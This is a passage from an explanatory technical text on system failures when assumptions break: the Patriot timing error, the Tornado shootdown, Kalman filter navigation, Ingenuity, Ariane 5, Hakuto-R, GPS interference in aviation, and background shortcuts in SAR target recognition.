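(0.8 × 2⁻²³) / 0.1 = 8 × 2⁻²³ = 2⁻²⁰

or about one part in a million. After 100 hours, which is 360,000 seconds, the error is 360,000 × 2⁻²⁰ = 0.3433 seconds. The same calculation reproduces the other time errors in GAO's table. The last column below shows how far a missile would travel in that time at GAO's stated speed.

| Running time (hours) | Time error (seconds) | Shift given by GAO (metres) | Shift at 3,750 mph (metres) |
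|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 575 |

GAO's distances imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, but 3,750 miles per hour is only about 1,676. GAO does not explain the difference, and may have used a higher speed for the table than for the text. The difference does not affect the result, because at any fixed speed the shift is proportional to running time. The shift was 20% of the range gate after 8 hours, so it would reach 50% after 20 hours and 250% after 100. Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%.

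### Errors that should have cancelled

A slow clock does not fully explain the failure. The only time measurement the computer needed to predict a missile's position was the interval between two radar pulses. If both pulse times are too small by one part in a million, the interval is too small by the same proportion. For pulses one second apart, that error would put the predicted position of a missile travelling at 2,000 metres per second off by about 2 millimetres, however long the battery had been running.

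Skeel found an explanation. When the Army adapted the software for fast missiles, programmers added a more accurate way to convert clock time. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but they did not add it to all of them. The computer could then subtract a less accurate time t₁ from a more accurate time t₂:

t₂ − t₁(1 − 2⁻²⁰) = (t₂ − t₁) + 2⁻²⁰t₁

The first term on the right is the correct interval. The second term is the error, which depends on how long the system had been running when the first pulse arrived, even if the next pulse followed almost immediately. Making one of the two times more accurate had removed an error that cancelled the error in the other. Correcting the −30-metre bias in the earlier error budget increased the total error in the same way.

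Skeel credits this explanation to "further inquiries" without naming anyone, and GAO does not mention the partial change. His account is still more convincing than GAO's because it explains how a clock error could affect a calculation based on intervals. It also helps explain why the tracking depended on the time since the system started, a question that *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure* (Ladkin, 2015) takes from another engineer. If Skeel is right, the programmers intended the tracking to depend only on an interval and made it depend on the running time by accident.

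An error that grows with running time is hard to find in a short test. GAO's table gives a shift of 7 metres after one hour, less than 3% of the range gate, and ordinary random errors could hide a shift that small. Repeating the one-hour test a hundred times would not make the shift larger if the computer restarted each time, so testers have to leave the system running for longer to find the error.

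### The warning about run times

The Israeli military had found the problem two weeks before the attack by using data recorders on its Patriot batteries. US commanders had declined to use recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing the 20% shift after 8 hours.

The office released a correction on 16 February. The office did not use the data to work out how long a battery could safely run, although simple proportion would have given the 20-hour limit. On 21 February it sent users a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not specify a number of hours. Army officials told GAO that they had assumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose a target.

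Nothing in the message indicated that the limit was less than a day, so a crew that had been running the system for four days might not have considered that very long. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock to zero in 60 to 90 seconds. The crew could have done this every few hours if they had known it was necessary.

The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. GAO was told that arranging transport in wartime had caused the delay. Saǧlam (2016) adds in *Deadly Round-Off Error* that the tapes had reached Riyadh on 24 February but did not have the highest delivery priority. The Army later ran an endurance test to look for other problems caused by long run times.

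A correct clock would probably have allowed the battery to track the Scud and fire, but it might not have saved the barracks. Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriot missiles could hit Scuds at all.

### Patriot and the Tornado, 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq War, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had tracked the aircraft correctly but classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

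The classification used the object's flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answered an electronic identification signal. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The Tornado's flight path met these criteria when it began its descent. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

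Broad criteria may catch a missile that intelligence services have missed or that an enemy has modified, as Iraq modified its Scuds before 1991. The inquiry's summary does not discuss this advantage. But broad criteria will also match more friendly aircraft, and whether that risk is acceptable depends on how many missiles and friendly aircraft are in the sky.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, counted only nine ballistic missile engagements in 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, compared with about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. It considered Patriot's largely automatic operation poorly suited to these conditions, although heavy missile attacks would require it.

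This is prior shift, as with the camera that flagged birds as drones. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, the Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 whose pilot also died. These two errors made up 18% of the engagements, although they amounted to only about one in 20,000 of the war's 41,000 flights. In a war with 200 missile engagements, the same two errors would have made up 1%. Because many batteries could see the same flight, the Defense Science Board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions.

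### An isolated battery

Coalition aircraft carried equipment that identified them by answering a coded radio signal, and an answer from the Tornado in the encrypted Mode 4 would have prevented the attack. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, and that the crew did not know about it. Certain power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning.

The battery could also have used Mode 1, an unencrypted code shared by all coalition aircraft, but nobody had loaded the codes. The inquiry thought this made the accident more likely. The codes might not have helped much if the power had failed, since the Tornado might not have answered in either mode.

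The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Without it, the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry suggested that this may have made it harder to get the Mode 1 codes, which were one means of identifying friendly aircraft. The crew also could not see the wider picture of air traffic, which might have shown them that a friendly aircraft was returning to base and so corrected the computer's mistake.

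The crew had little time to look for other evidence. According to the inquiry, they had about a minute to decide, while Hawley says they had less than 10 seconds. The two accounts may count from different points, but neither explains its figure. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. Their training, like the software, focused on generic threats and gave less attention to Iraq's weapons or to false alarms.

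US Central Command's investigation blamed the identification equipment and found that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Both findings are consistent with the British inquiry, but the emphasis on the aircraft's faulty equipment is misleading. Some equipment was bound to fail over 41,000 flights, so a safe procedure could not depend on every aircraft responding.

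Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying targets. The developers did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training did not cover it. The developers assumed that operators would compensate for the computer's mistakes but never tested whether they could. The Defense Science Board adds that Mode 4 had already performed poorly in many training exercises.

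After the Tornado's loss, the RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended testing every aircraft's identification equipment after take-off and fitting a cockpit warning covering every type of failure. The Defense Science Board called for repairs to Mode 4, safe corridors for returning aircraft and more operator control over Patriot.

Giving operators more control helps only if they have the knowledge and information to overrule the computer. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software and a larger command post meant to give crews a better picture of the airspace. Hawley, whose team took part, reports that crews completed their training without reaching the required performance, and that friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still too frequent in the test. The Army's evaluators concluded that operators needed more than the standard training to use the new software.

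## Navigation errors that grow inside the estimator

The clock error in the Patriot battery at Dhahran grew by the same amount every hour, but navigation errors can grow much faster. A vehicle that can't measure its position directly has to estimate it from its own movements. Each estimate starts from the previous one, so earlier errors carry over. A state estimator, software that combines sensor readings with a model of the vehicle's motion, limits this growth by checking the estimate against outside measurements such as camera images or satellite signals. This works only while the estimator's assumptions about those measurements are right.

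### Dead reckoning

Dead reckoning means estimating position from a known starting point and the movement since then. An inertial navigation system does this with accelerometers and gyroscopes, which measure acceleration and rotation. Its software adds up acceleration over time to get velocity, then adds up velocity over time to get position.

Suppose an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount b. After time t, the estimated velocity is wrong by bt and the estimated position by ½bt². If b is 0.001 metres per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of the Earth's gravity, the position error is 1.8 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten.

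Engineers measure an accelerometer's bias before use and subtract it, so b is the remaining bias. The correction is an assumed input. If the bias changes with temperature, for example, a correction measured in a warm workshop would be wrong on a cold day.

A gyroscope error makes the position error grow faster still. The system has to subtract gravity from the accelerometer readings, and if its estimate of the vehicle's tilt is wrong, some of the gravity remains and looks like sideways acceleration. A constant gyroscope bias d makes the tilt error grow with time t, which produces a position error of gdt³/6, where g is gravitational acceleration. A bias of one degree per hour produces an error of about 1.7 kilometres in ten minutes.

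These formulas are accurate only for short periods. Near the Earth's surface, a horizontal position error also changes the direction of gravity that the system calculates, and this pulls the estimate back towards the true position. The accelerometer bias of 0.001 m/s² would therefore cause an error of about 0.8 kilometres after an hour, compared with 6.5 kilometres from ½bt². Height errors are not corrected in this way. If the estimated height is too great, the system subtracts too little gravity and the estimate rises further.

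### How a Kalman filter works

The standard way to correct dead reckoning is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. The filter stores an estimate and its variance, P, the square of the estimate's typical error. For example, the underwater vehicle approaching the harbour wall might have an estimated distance of 100 metres and a variance of 3. One cycle of the filter has four steps.

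1. Predict. The motion model puts the vehicle 1 metre closer, at 99 metres. The movement is itself uncertain, so the filter adds a variance Q, here 1, which raises P to 4.
2. Compare. The sonar gives 104 metres. The innovation, which is the difference between this measurement and the predicted one, is 5 metres.
3. Weight. The filter calculates K = P/(P + R), where R is the variance of the sonar's random error. If that error is typically 4 metres, R is 16 and K is 0.2.
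4. Correct. The filter moves the estimate by K times the innovation, from 99 to 100 metres, and reduces the variance to (1 − K)P, or 3.2.

A real navigation filter estimates position, velocity and attitude together, using matrices instead of these single numbers. It also stores how errors in one quantity are correlated with errors in another, so a position measurement can correct the estimated velocity or accelerometer bias.

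Designers choose Q and R, usually from tests. If rougher water raises the sonar's typical error to 12 metres, the correct weight for the next reading in the example would be 0.03, but a filter with a fixed R would still use 0.2 and its estimate would follow the noise. If Q is too small, the filter gives new readings too little weight. If a designer expects the vehicle to stay still and sets Q to zero, each reading gets less weight than the one before, and after 100 readings the weight is about 1%. If a current then pushes the vehicle 10 metres, the next reading moves the estimate by only 10 centimetres.

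The variance P may not reflect these errors. In the basic filter, the formulas for P and K contain Q and R but none of the measurements, so P is the same after a series of 5-metre innovations as after 50-metre ones. Similarly, a classifier's confidence score may not reflect the errors caused by a concept shift. Engineers can use a separate chi-square test to check whether the innovations are larger than P and R imply.

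That check works only if the error shows up in the innovations. The filter also uses a measurement model to predict what the sensor should read in a given position. For the sonar, that prediction depends on the speed of sound, which the vehicle's designers set too high. If the vehicle hovers, the estimated distance settles too high by the same proportion. Each new echo then agrees with the prediction, so the innovations are small, and no choice of Q or R would remove the bias.

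### Ingenuity's mistimed images

Ingenuity was a small helicopter that NASA flew on Mars between 2021 and 2024. Its chief pilot, Håvard Grip, describes its estimator in NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*. The estimator used accelerometers and gyroscopes for dead reckoning, and the control system adjusted the rotors in response 500 times a second. A downward-facing camera took 30 pictures a second. For each picture, the software used the timestamp to predict where rocks and sand ripples from earlier pictures should appear. It then found where they did appear and used the difference to correct its estimates of position, velocity and attitude.

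On its sixth flight, on 22 May 2021, Ingenuity climbed to 10 metres and flew 150 metres at 4 metres per second. About 54 seconds into the flight, the system lost one image, and every later image arrived with an inaccurate timestamp. The software therefore compared good images with predictions for the wrong moment. Grip writes that it constantly "corrected" its estimates for "phantom errors". The helicopter swung back and forth, at times tilting by more than 20 degrees, and its power consumption spiked.

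Grip does not give the size of the timing error. If it was one frame, or 1/30 of a second, the helicopter would have moved about 0.13 metres at 4 metres per second. From a height of 10 metres, that movement shifts the image as much as a tilt of about 0.8 degrees.

A position error of 0.13 metres would have been harmless. In perfectly steady flight, the timing error would cancel between two images that were late by the same amount, as equal errors in Patriot's two pulse times would have done. It does not cancel when the helicopter is tilting, because the attitude changes between frames, by about 0.7 degrees at a tilt rate of 20 degrees per second. The software then compares the picture with the wrong attitude and wrongly adjusts a good estimate. The controller responds to the adjustment by tilting the helicopter again, which produces another error. This loop probably kept the oscillation going.

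Grip credits the helicopter's survival largely to its stability margin, the amount of error, including timing error, that its control system could tolerate before becoming unstable. A simple feedback loop shows how such a margin works. Suppose a controller reduces an error x at a rate k times its size, but acts on a measurement that is τ seconds old:

dx/dt = −k x(t − τ)

If kτ is less than π/2, the error dies away, though it may oscillate first. Above π/2, each correction arrives so late that it adds to the next swing, and the oscillation grows. With k = 5 per second, the loop stays stable with delays of up to 0.31 seconds, or about nine frames. With k = 50, it would respond ten times as quickly, but a delay of one frame would make it unstable. Ingenuity's control system was much more complicated, and a wrong timestamp is not quite the same as a delay, but its designers faced a similar choice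 between fast response and tolerance of error. None of the first five flights had needed all of the tolerance they built in.

The software also stopped using the camera in the last part of the descent, to keep the estimates smooth during landing. The oscillation stopped, and Ingenuity landed within about 5 metres of its target. Dead reckoning was accurate enough for such a short time, because an accelerometer bias of 0.001 metres per second squared adds only 5 centimetres of position error over ten seconds.

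### Ingenuity over featureless sand

Ingenuity's last flight, on 18 January 2024, failed for a different reason. JPL, which built the helicopter, reports in *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) that engineers had designed the camera system for flat, pebbly ground. They had planned up to five test flights in 30 days. By its 72nd flight, almost three years later, Ingenuity had reached an area of steep, nearly featureless sand ripples.

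There had been warnings on the two previous flights. JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024) describes the widest stretch of such terrain the helicopter had ever crossed. SpaceNews quotes team leader Travis Brown as saying the navigation system was "starting to struggle" on that flight, though still within past experience. On Flight 71 the system triggered an emergency landing, and Ingenuity touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times the speed it was built for.

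Ingenuity's Flight 72 was a short vertical hop to help the team work out where the helicopter was. It avoided a long flight over the sand, but the camera still had only sand below it. The helicopter climbed to 12 metres and began to descend after 19 seconds. At around 20 seconds the software could not find enough features to track, and by 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground and out of contact.

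The lack of features made the estimator rely more on dead reckoning for those 12 seconds. If the camera contributed nothing and the estimated tilt was wrong by just one degree, Mars's gravity would add about 0.065 metres per second to the velocity error every second. The error would pass the design limit for sideways speed at landing, 0.5 metres per second, after about eight seconds and reach nearly 0.8 after 12. The one-degree figure is only an illustration, because the investigators have not published the tilt error.

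In the scenario investigators consider most likely, Ingenuity hit the slope of a ripple while moving sideways at high speed, then pitched and rolled abruptly. This overloaded the spinning blades, and all four broke about a third of the way from the tip. Vibration then tore the rest of one blade off at the root, and the demand for power cut communications. The similar damage to all four blades suggested that bending had broken them, though the team had first suspected that they struck the ground.

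Grip told JPL that several scenarios were consistent with the data. According to SpaceNews, he also said fatigue, or unseen damage from Flight 71, might have broken the blades just before touchdown. The evidence for the navigation failure is stronger than the evidence for how the blades broke. Flight data showed the loss of features, and marks in the sand showed that the helicopter had bounced and ploughed through the surface. Grip named "visually bland terrain" as the root cause, possibly combined with steep slopes.

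Flying over terrain outside Ingenuity's operating envelope was defensible, because the helicopter was an experiment that had already flown 67 more times than planned, and staying over pebbly ground would have meant exploring less of Mars. But the earlier flights were weak evidence of how this one would go, since most of them had been over ground with plenty of rocks.

### Ariane 5 and software from Ariane 4

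The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its first flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the inertial reference system, a unit with gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. The unit's design, including its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

Before launch, the unit has to find which way is down and which is north. Its alignment software does this with a filter that assumes the rocket is standing still at a known position. This assumption is useful on the launch pad, where any measured movement must be an error in the sensors or the alignment. After lift-off the movement is real, but the filter still treats it as sensor error. This is a concept shift, because the correct interpretation of the same reading has changed.

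Ariane 4's engineers left the alignment running for about the first 40 seconds of flight. They did this so that the launch team could resume a countdown stopped in its last seconds without spending 45 minutes or more on a new alignment. The team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

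The alignment software calculated horizontal bias, a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number became too large to convert, and the computer shut down, as its specification required. The alignment would have stopped by itself about ten seconds later.

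The backup unit could not take over because it ran identical software and had shut down 0.05 seconds earlier for the same reason. The main computer then read diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to correct a change of direction that had not happened, and the rocket turned so sharply that the airflow tore off its boosters.

Horizontal bias had no effect on the flight until it passed the limit, so an engineer watching the rocket's position and attitude would have seen nothing wrong as the bias grew. An accelerometer bias, by contrast, causes a position error that builds up from the start.

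The Board blames a habit in the Ariane programme of preparing only for random hardware faults. A backup works well against those. If each unit has an independent one in 1,000 chance of failing on a flight, both will fail on an average of one flight in a million. But these two units ran the same software, so they had the same design error, and on this flight they received nearly the same inputs.

Engineers had looked for conversions that might overflow and found seven variables at risk. They protected four. To keep the computer's workload below 80% of its capacity, they left the other three unprotected, including horizontal bias, reasoning that these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of horizontal bias on Ariane 4. The Board found no sign that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data, and the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's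 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

A realistic test would probably have exposed the fault. The project simulated many complete flights but used a software model in place of the real inertial units. It had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992, partly because they had already passed their own tests and partly because the simulator could not produce precise enough signals for them. The Board accepted these reasons as technically valid but thought it better to sacrifice some precision and test the whole system. The European Space Agency's *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996) notes that the simulations did not take the alignment function into account. They therefore could not have found this fault, however many flights they covered. After the accident, investigators ran the inertial software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the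 failure.

The Board recommended switching off alignment at lift-off, adding trajectory data to specifications and tests, and identifying every implicit assumption in the code about the values it would receive. It also recommended that no sensor stop sending its best available data. That would have helped on this flight because the number that overflowed served no purpose after lift-off.

### Hakuto-R at the crater rim

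An estimator may discard a sensor's data even when the sensor is still working properly. This is how the Japanese company ispace lost its first Moon lander, Hakuto-R Mission 1, on 26 April 2023. According to ispace (2023), the lander completed its planned deceleration and slowed to less than 1 metre per second, but it was still about 5 kilometres above the surface when its estimated altitude was zero. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell.

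On its way to the landing site, the lander had passed over a cliff about 3 kilometres high at the rim of a crater, and the measured altitude rose sharply. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, identifies the crater as Atlas and notes that the laser rangefinder's reading was correct. But it differed so much from the estimated altitude that the software classified it as a sensor fault and blocked the rangefinder's data from then on.

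The designers had included this filter because a faulty altimeter can give wildly wrong readings. A Kalman filter with a weight of 0.2 would move the estimate by 600 metres after a single reading that was 3 kilometres out. Many estimators therefore have a gate, a limit on the size of the innovation they will accept. Suppose, for illustration, that innovations are typically about 200 metres and the gate is three times that, or 600 metres. A real change of 3 kilometres would fall far outside it.

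After the first rejection, the estimate receives no correction, so the next reading is also about 3 kilometres away from it and would fail the same test. Patriot's range gate had a similar effect at Dhahran. The cliff accounts for only 3 kilometres of the 5-kilometre error in Hakuto-R's altitude estimate. The other 2 kilometres may have built up as dead reckoning continued without the rangefinder, but ispace does not explain them.

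A loose connection would tend to produce scattered readings, whereas the rangefinder would have steadily shown the lander about 3 kilometres higher than expected. That consistency is evidence against a fault, although a sensor can also fail by developing a constant offset. A terrain map would have been more conclusive, because it would have shown a 3-kilometre drop along the route.

ispace changed the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021. It ran many landing simulations, but they did not adequately include the terrain on the new route. The software's limit on believable changes in altitude relied on an assumption about the ground beneath the lander, much as Ariane's unprotected variable relied on an assumption about the rocket's trajectory. In both projects, the information needed to check the assumption existed before launch. ispace calls the software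 error the "most likely" reason for the wrong altitude, and this explanation fits the flight data it describes.

### Interference with satellite navigation

Satellite navigation is harder to plan for than fixed terrain such as crater rims, because people can interfere with the signals during a flight. An aircraft's receiver calculates position and time from weak radio signals sent by GPS and other navigation satellites. In guidance on a safety bulletin of 3 July, EASA (2026) distinguishes jamming, which prevents a receiver from picking up the satellites, from spoofing, in which counterfeit signals cause it to calculate a false position or time.

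Jamming removes the satellite measurement, and the aircraft falls back on its inertial system and ground radio beacons. The crew usually notices immediately. Spoofing supplies a false measurement that may look normal. The estimator's measurement model is built on the assumption that the signals came from the satellites, and a false position close enough to the predicted one will pass the kind of check that rejected Hakuto-R's correct altitude. EASA lists errors in the combined inertial and satellite position among the symptoms of spoofing.

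The effects can spread to equipment that does not navigate. A terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a map of the ground, so a false position over a mountain can trigger a pull-up warning. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) mentions climbs that crews had not coordinated with controllers.

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, publishes the rate at which aircraft lose GPS. Its figures come from data recorded on the aircraft, not from pilots' reports. The series begins in August 2021, and the 2025 figure is provisional.

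| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 | 57.1 |

IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) counts about 1.5 million GNSS signal losses in 30.7 million flights. The rate of loss doubled in four years, although it hardly rose in 2025. The assessment identifies military forces as the main source of deliberate, disruptive interference with civil aviation. According to Aviation Week's *Spoofing*, false navigation signals are mostly meant for military aircraft and drones, but airliners receive them too.

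These figures understate spoofing, because an aircraft that accepts a false signal has not lost GPS. IATA is still developing a way to measure spoofing from flight data. Crew reports suggest a steeper rise. AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks* puts the increase since 2023 at 67% for jamming and 193% for spoofing, though some of that could reflect greater awareness among pilots.

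Interference has not increased everywhere. Latvia's air navigation service recorded 379 cases in the first four months of 2026, 5% fewer than a year earlier, according to BB.LV's *Latvia Reports Hundreds of GPS Interferences in the Sky* (2026). Increases and decreases in totals based on airline reports are both uncertain, because EASA's guidance lets airlines leave out jamming that had no effect on safety. EASA's own map uses position-quality data that aircraft broadcast. On 25 November 2026, it listed 43 blocks of airspace, from Helsinki to Bangkok, as the main areas affected during the previous week.

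GPS interference can also occur without warning in places that rarely have it. On 9 November 2026, about fifty aircraft over the Netherlands had disrupted GPS for around 20 minutes, according to a tracking website cited in IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). Seven aircraft bound for Schiphol reported problems, and all landed safely using other systems. Dutch air traffic control thought jamming was likely, but nobody had established the source.

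Losing GPS for 20 minutes is manageable for an airliner. Ben Mohr of Honeywell, which sells inertial systems, told Aviation Week that these systems work well without GPS for long periods. With the accelerometer bias used earlier, the error after 30 minutes would be about a kilometre. That is acceptable in cruise, where aircraft normally keep several kilometres apart horizontally or fly at different heights, but it is far too much for finding a runway in fog. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA also found a significant number of cases in which a receiver took more than 30 minutes to recover from interference.

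Inertial navigation is a weaker defence if the estimator has already used false satellite positions. A filter that uses satellite positions to correct its estimates of velocity and accelerometer bias can stay wrong after the false signal stops, so crews need a position from an independent source. EASA tells them to monitor their position with navigation aids that do not use satellites, and asks air traffic services to keep ground beacons working.

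EASA and EUROCONTROL assume that interference will continue for the foreseeable future and consider it impossible to fit technical solutions to every aircraft type in the short term. A new receiver standard, due for consultation in 2026 or 2027, would require receivers to recover once an aircraft leaves the affected area. Until then, their plan relies mainly on procedures, training and ground beacons. The beacons also depend partly on satellites, since in very severe cases interference has disrupted the flights that check their calibration.

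## Target recognition when the sensor, weather or target changes

Automatic target recognition is software that detects objects in data from a camera, radar or sonar and assigns them to classes such as "truck" or "missile launcher". Its developers usually train a neural network on labelled images. The network depends on whatever distinguished the classes in those images, which may not be the objects themselves. The software can find familiar features in the wrong object and report a match. This differs from the failure on Ingenuity, which crashed after its software stopped finding features it could track.

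### Why a classifier uses the background

If every tank in a training set stands on grass and every truck on gravel, a network can tell them apart just as well by the ground as by the vehicles, and training rewards it equally for using either. The same can happen if one camera took all the tank pictures, or if an aircraft photographed the trucks only from directly above. Researchers call reliance on such cues shortcut learning.

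A simple classifier might multiply the odds from two independent clues, an object's shape and the ground under it. The shape of a tank makes "tank" four times as likely as "truck", and grass makes it 50 times as likely. For a tank on grass, the odds are therefore 200 to 1, or 99.5% confidence. If the tank drives onto gravel, which favours "truck" by 50 to 1, the odds become 50 to 4 in favour of "truck", and the classifier is wrong with 93% confidence. From the shape alone, it would have chosen "tank" with 80% confidence.

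A neural network gives each class a raw score z and usually converts the scores to confidences with the softmax formula:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With three classes, raw scores of 8, 3 and 2 give the first class a confidence of 99%, and so do scores of −2, −7 and −8, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores. An unfamiliar object that matches every class badly can therefore still get a high confidence if it matches one class much less badly than the others. The confidences always add up to 1, so the formula divides all the confidence among the classes in the training set unless the developers add a class for "none of these".

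### The MSTAR radar images

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms an image by combining radio echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects along its path. It works at night and in any weather, but its images depend heavily on the viewing angle. The depression angle, θ, is how far below the horizontal the radar looks. A vehicle 2 metres high casts a radar shadow 2/tan θ metres long, which is 7.5 metres at 15 degrees and 2 metres at 45 degrees.

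The radar's software also needs an accurate record of the aircraft's movement. In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) got this record from a Kalman filter that combined satellite and inertial navigation. An error in a state estimate can therefore blur the image a classifier receives.

The best-known public set of SAR images is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA released in the late 1990s. Liu and colleagues estimate that more than half of all studies of SAR target recognition still use it. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes its standard operating condition, in which researchers train on 3,671 images taken at 17 degrees and test on 3,203 taken at 15. That difference lengthens the shadow of a 2-metre vehicle by only about a metre. Extended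 operating conditions involve bigger changes, such as a much steeper angle, a different version of the same vehicle, added noise or a partly hidden target.

Networks now score about 99% in the standard condition. This is misleading partly because the test images have the same backgrounds as the training images. According to the survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), researchers also know all the test images in advance and can tune their methods to suit them.

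Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how accurately a network could identify vehicles from the background alone. The images showed ten types of military vehicle and were 128 pixels square. Shaya blanked out the central 96 × 96 pixels of each one, which removed the vehicle and left a narrow frame of ground, then trained a network on the frames. The network identified the correct vehicle type 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

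The vehicle is also enough for a high score. A network that received only the central 64 × 64 pixels scored 98.5%, almost as much as the 99.1% for whole images. A network trained on whole images could therefore use the ground, but the 73.3% doesn't prove that it does. Shaya cites a more direct, earlier experiment in which Belloni and colleagues trained a classifier and then removed the background from images. Its accuracy dropped from 98% to 33%, nearly as low as the 27% they got by hiding the vehicle. Some of that drop probably came from the blank areas, which were unlike anything in the training set.

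Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, used the Shapley value to measure how far networks depend on the background. It credits each part of an image with its average contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. With only two parts, a vehicle V and a background B, the background's share of the accuracy a is

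φ_B = ½[a(B) − a(nothing)] + ½[a(V and B) − a(V)]

Shaya obtained 74.9% accuracy from the background alone, with the central 64 × 64 pixels removed, so the background's share is ½(74.9 − 10) + ½(99.1 − 98.5), or about 33 of the 89 points above guessing. Shaya trained a separate network for each kind of input, so this figure describes how informative the background is. A single network might use the background more or less. Li and colleagues attribute the problem partly to MSTAR itself, in which the ground's texture and its brightness relative to the vehicles are similar in training and test images.

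### Changes of scene and angle

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR as a harder replacement for MSTAR. They flew a drone-mounted radar over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes, then tested ten classifiers under different kinds of shift. The table gives the best accuracy any of the ten achieved, compared with 2.5% for random guessing.

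| Change between training and test | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (random split of the images) | 96.4 |
| Different radar frequency band | 89.2 |
| Different polarisation (orientation of the radio waves) | 84.6 |
| Depression angle of 15° in training, 30° to 60° in test | 43.1 |
| Open ground in training, city, factory and woodland in test | 33.6 |
| Vehicles seen from a 60° range of directions in training, all others in test | 29.0 |

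Changing the radar's settings lowered scores by 7 to 12 points, while changing the scene or viewing angle lowered them by more than 50. Oddly, several networks did better on vehicles seen from the side opposite the training directions than on those seen from in between, probably because a boxy vehicle looks similar from opposite ends.

The 96.4% is probably too high for a fair comparison. The radar recorded each view in four polarisations, and a random split can put one polarisation of a view in the training set and another in the test set. The new-scene networks also had only 19,584 training images, compared with 68,091 for the random split. Both exaggerate the effect of the shift.

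In a second experiment, Shaya trained every network on 230 images per type of vehicle, so that the quantity of data was the same, and tested the networks at angles missing from their training. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% when it was 30 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Covering more angles with the same number of images did not help. When tested at 45 degrees, a network trained only on images from 30 degrees scored 71.0%, but one trained on images from both 15 and 30 degrees scored 63.9%, because it had fewer images from 30 degrees, the closer angle.

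Images at 60 degrees were the hardest to recognise. Shaya suggests, without having tested it, that shadows, layover and the main reflecting surfaces all change fastest at steep angles. Layover shifts the top of a vehicle towards the radar in the image, by the vehicle's height times the tangent of the angle. For a vehicle 2 metres high, this shift grows from 2 to 3.5 metres between 45 and 60 degrees, which fits the explanation. But shadows change more slowly at steep angles, shortening by 4 metres between 15 and 30 degrees and by less than a metre between 45 and 60.

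For new scenes, Shaya again trained networks with and without the background. On whole images, accuracy was 96.8% in the training scenes and 22.8% in new ones. Cropping the images to a square around the vehicle raised accuracy in new scenes to 30.8%. The background had misled the network, as gravel misled the tank classifier, but cropping recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. The square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle's bounding box only 45, so about two-thirds of the cropped image was background. Buildings and trees can also hide part of a vehicle or add their own echoes to it, and blanking out the surroundings does not undo either effect.

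More radar data did not fix the problem either. SARATR-X is a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. On whole images from familiar scenes, it did about as well as Shaya's other network, but it did 4 to 6 points better when the vehicle was missing. In new scenes it scored only 16.8%. The pretraining may have made it better at recognising ground textures, though Shaya did not test this.

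### Missing views and other sensors

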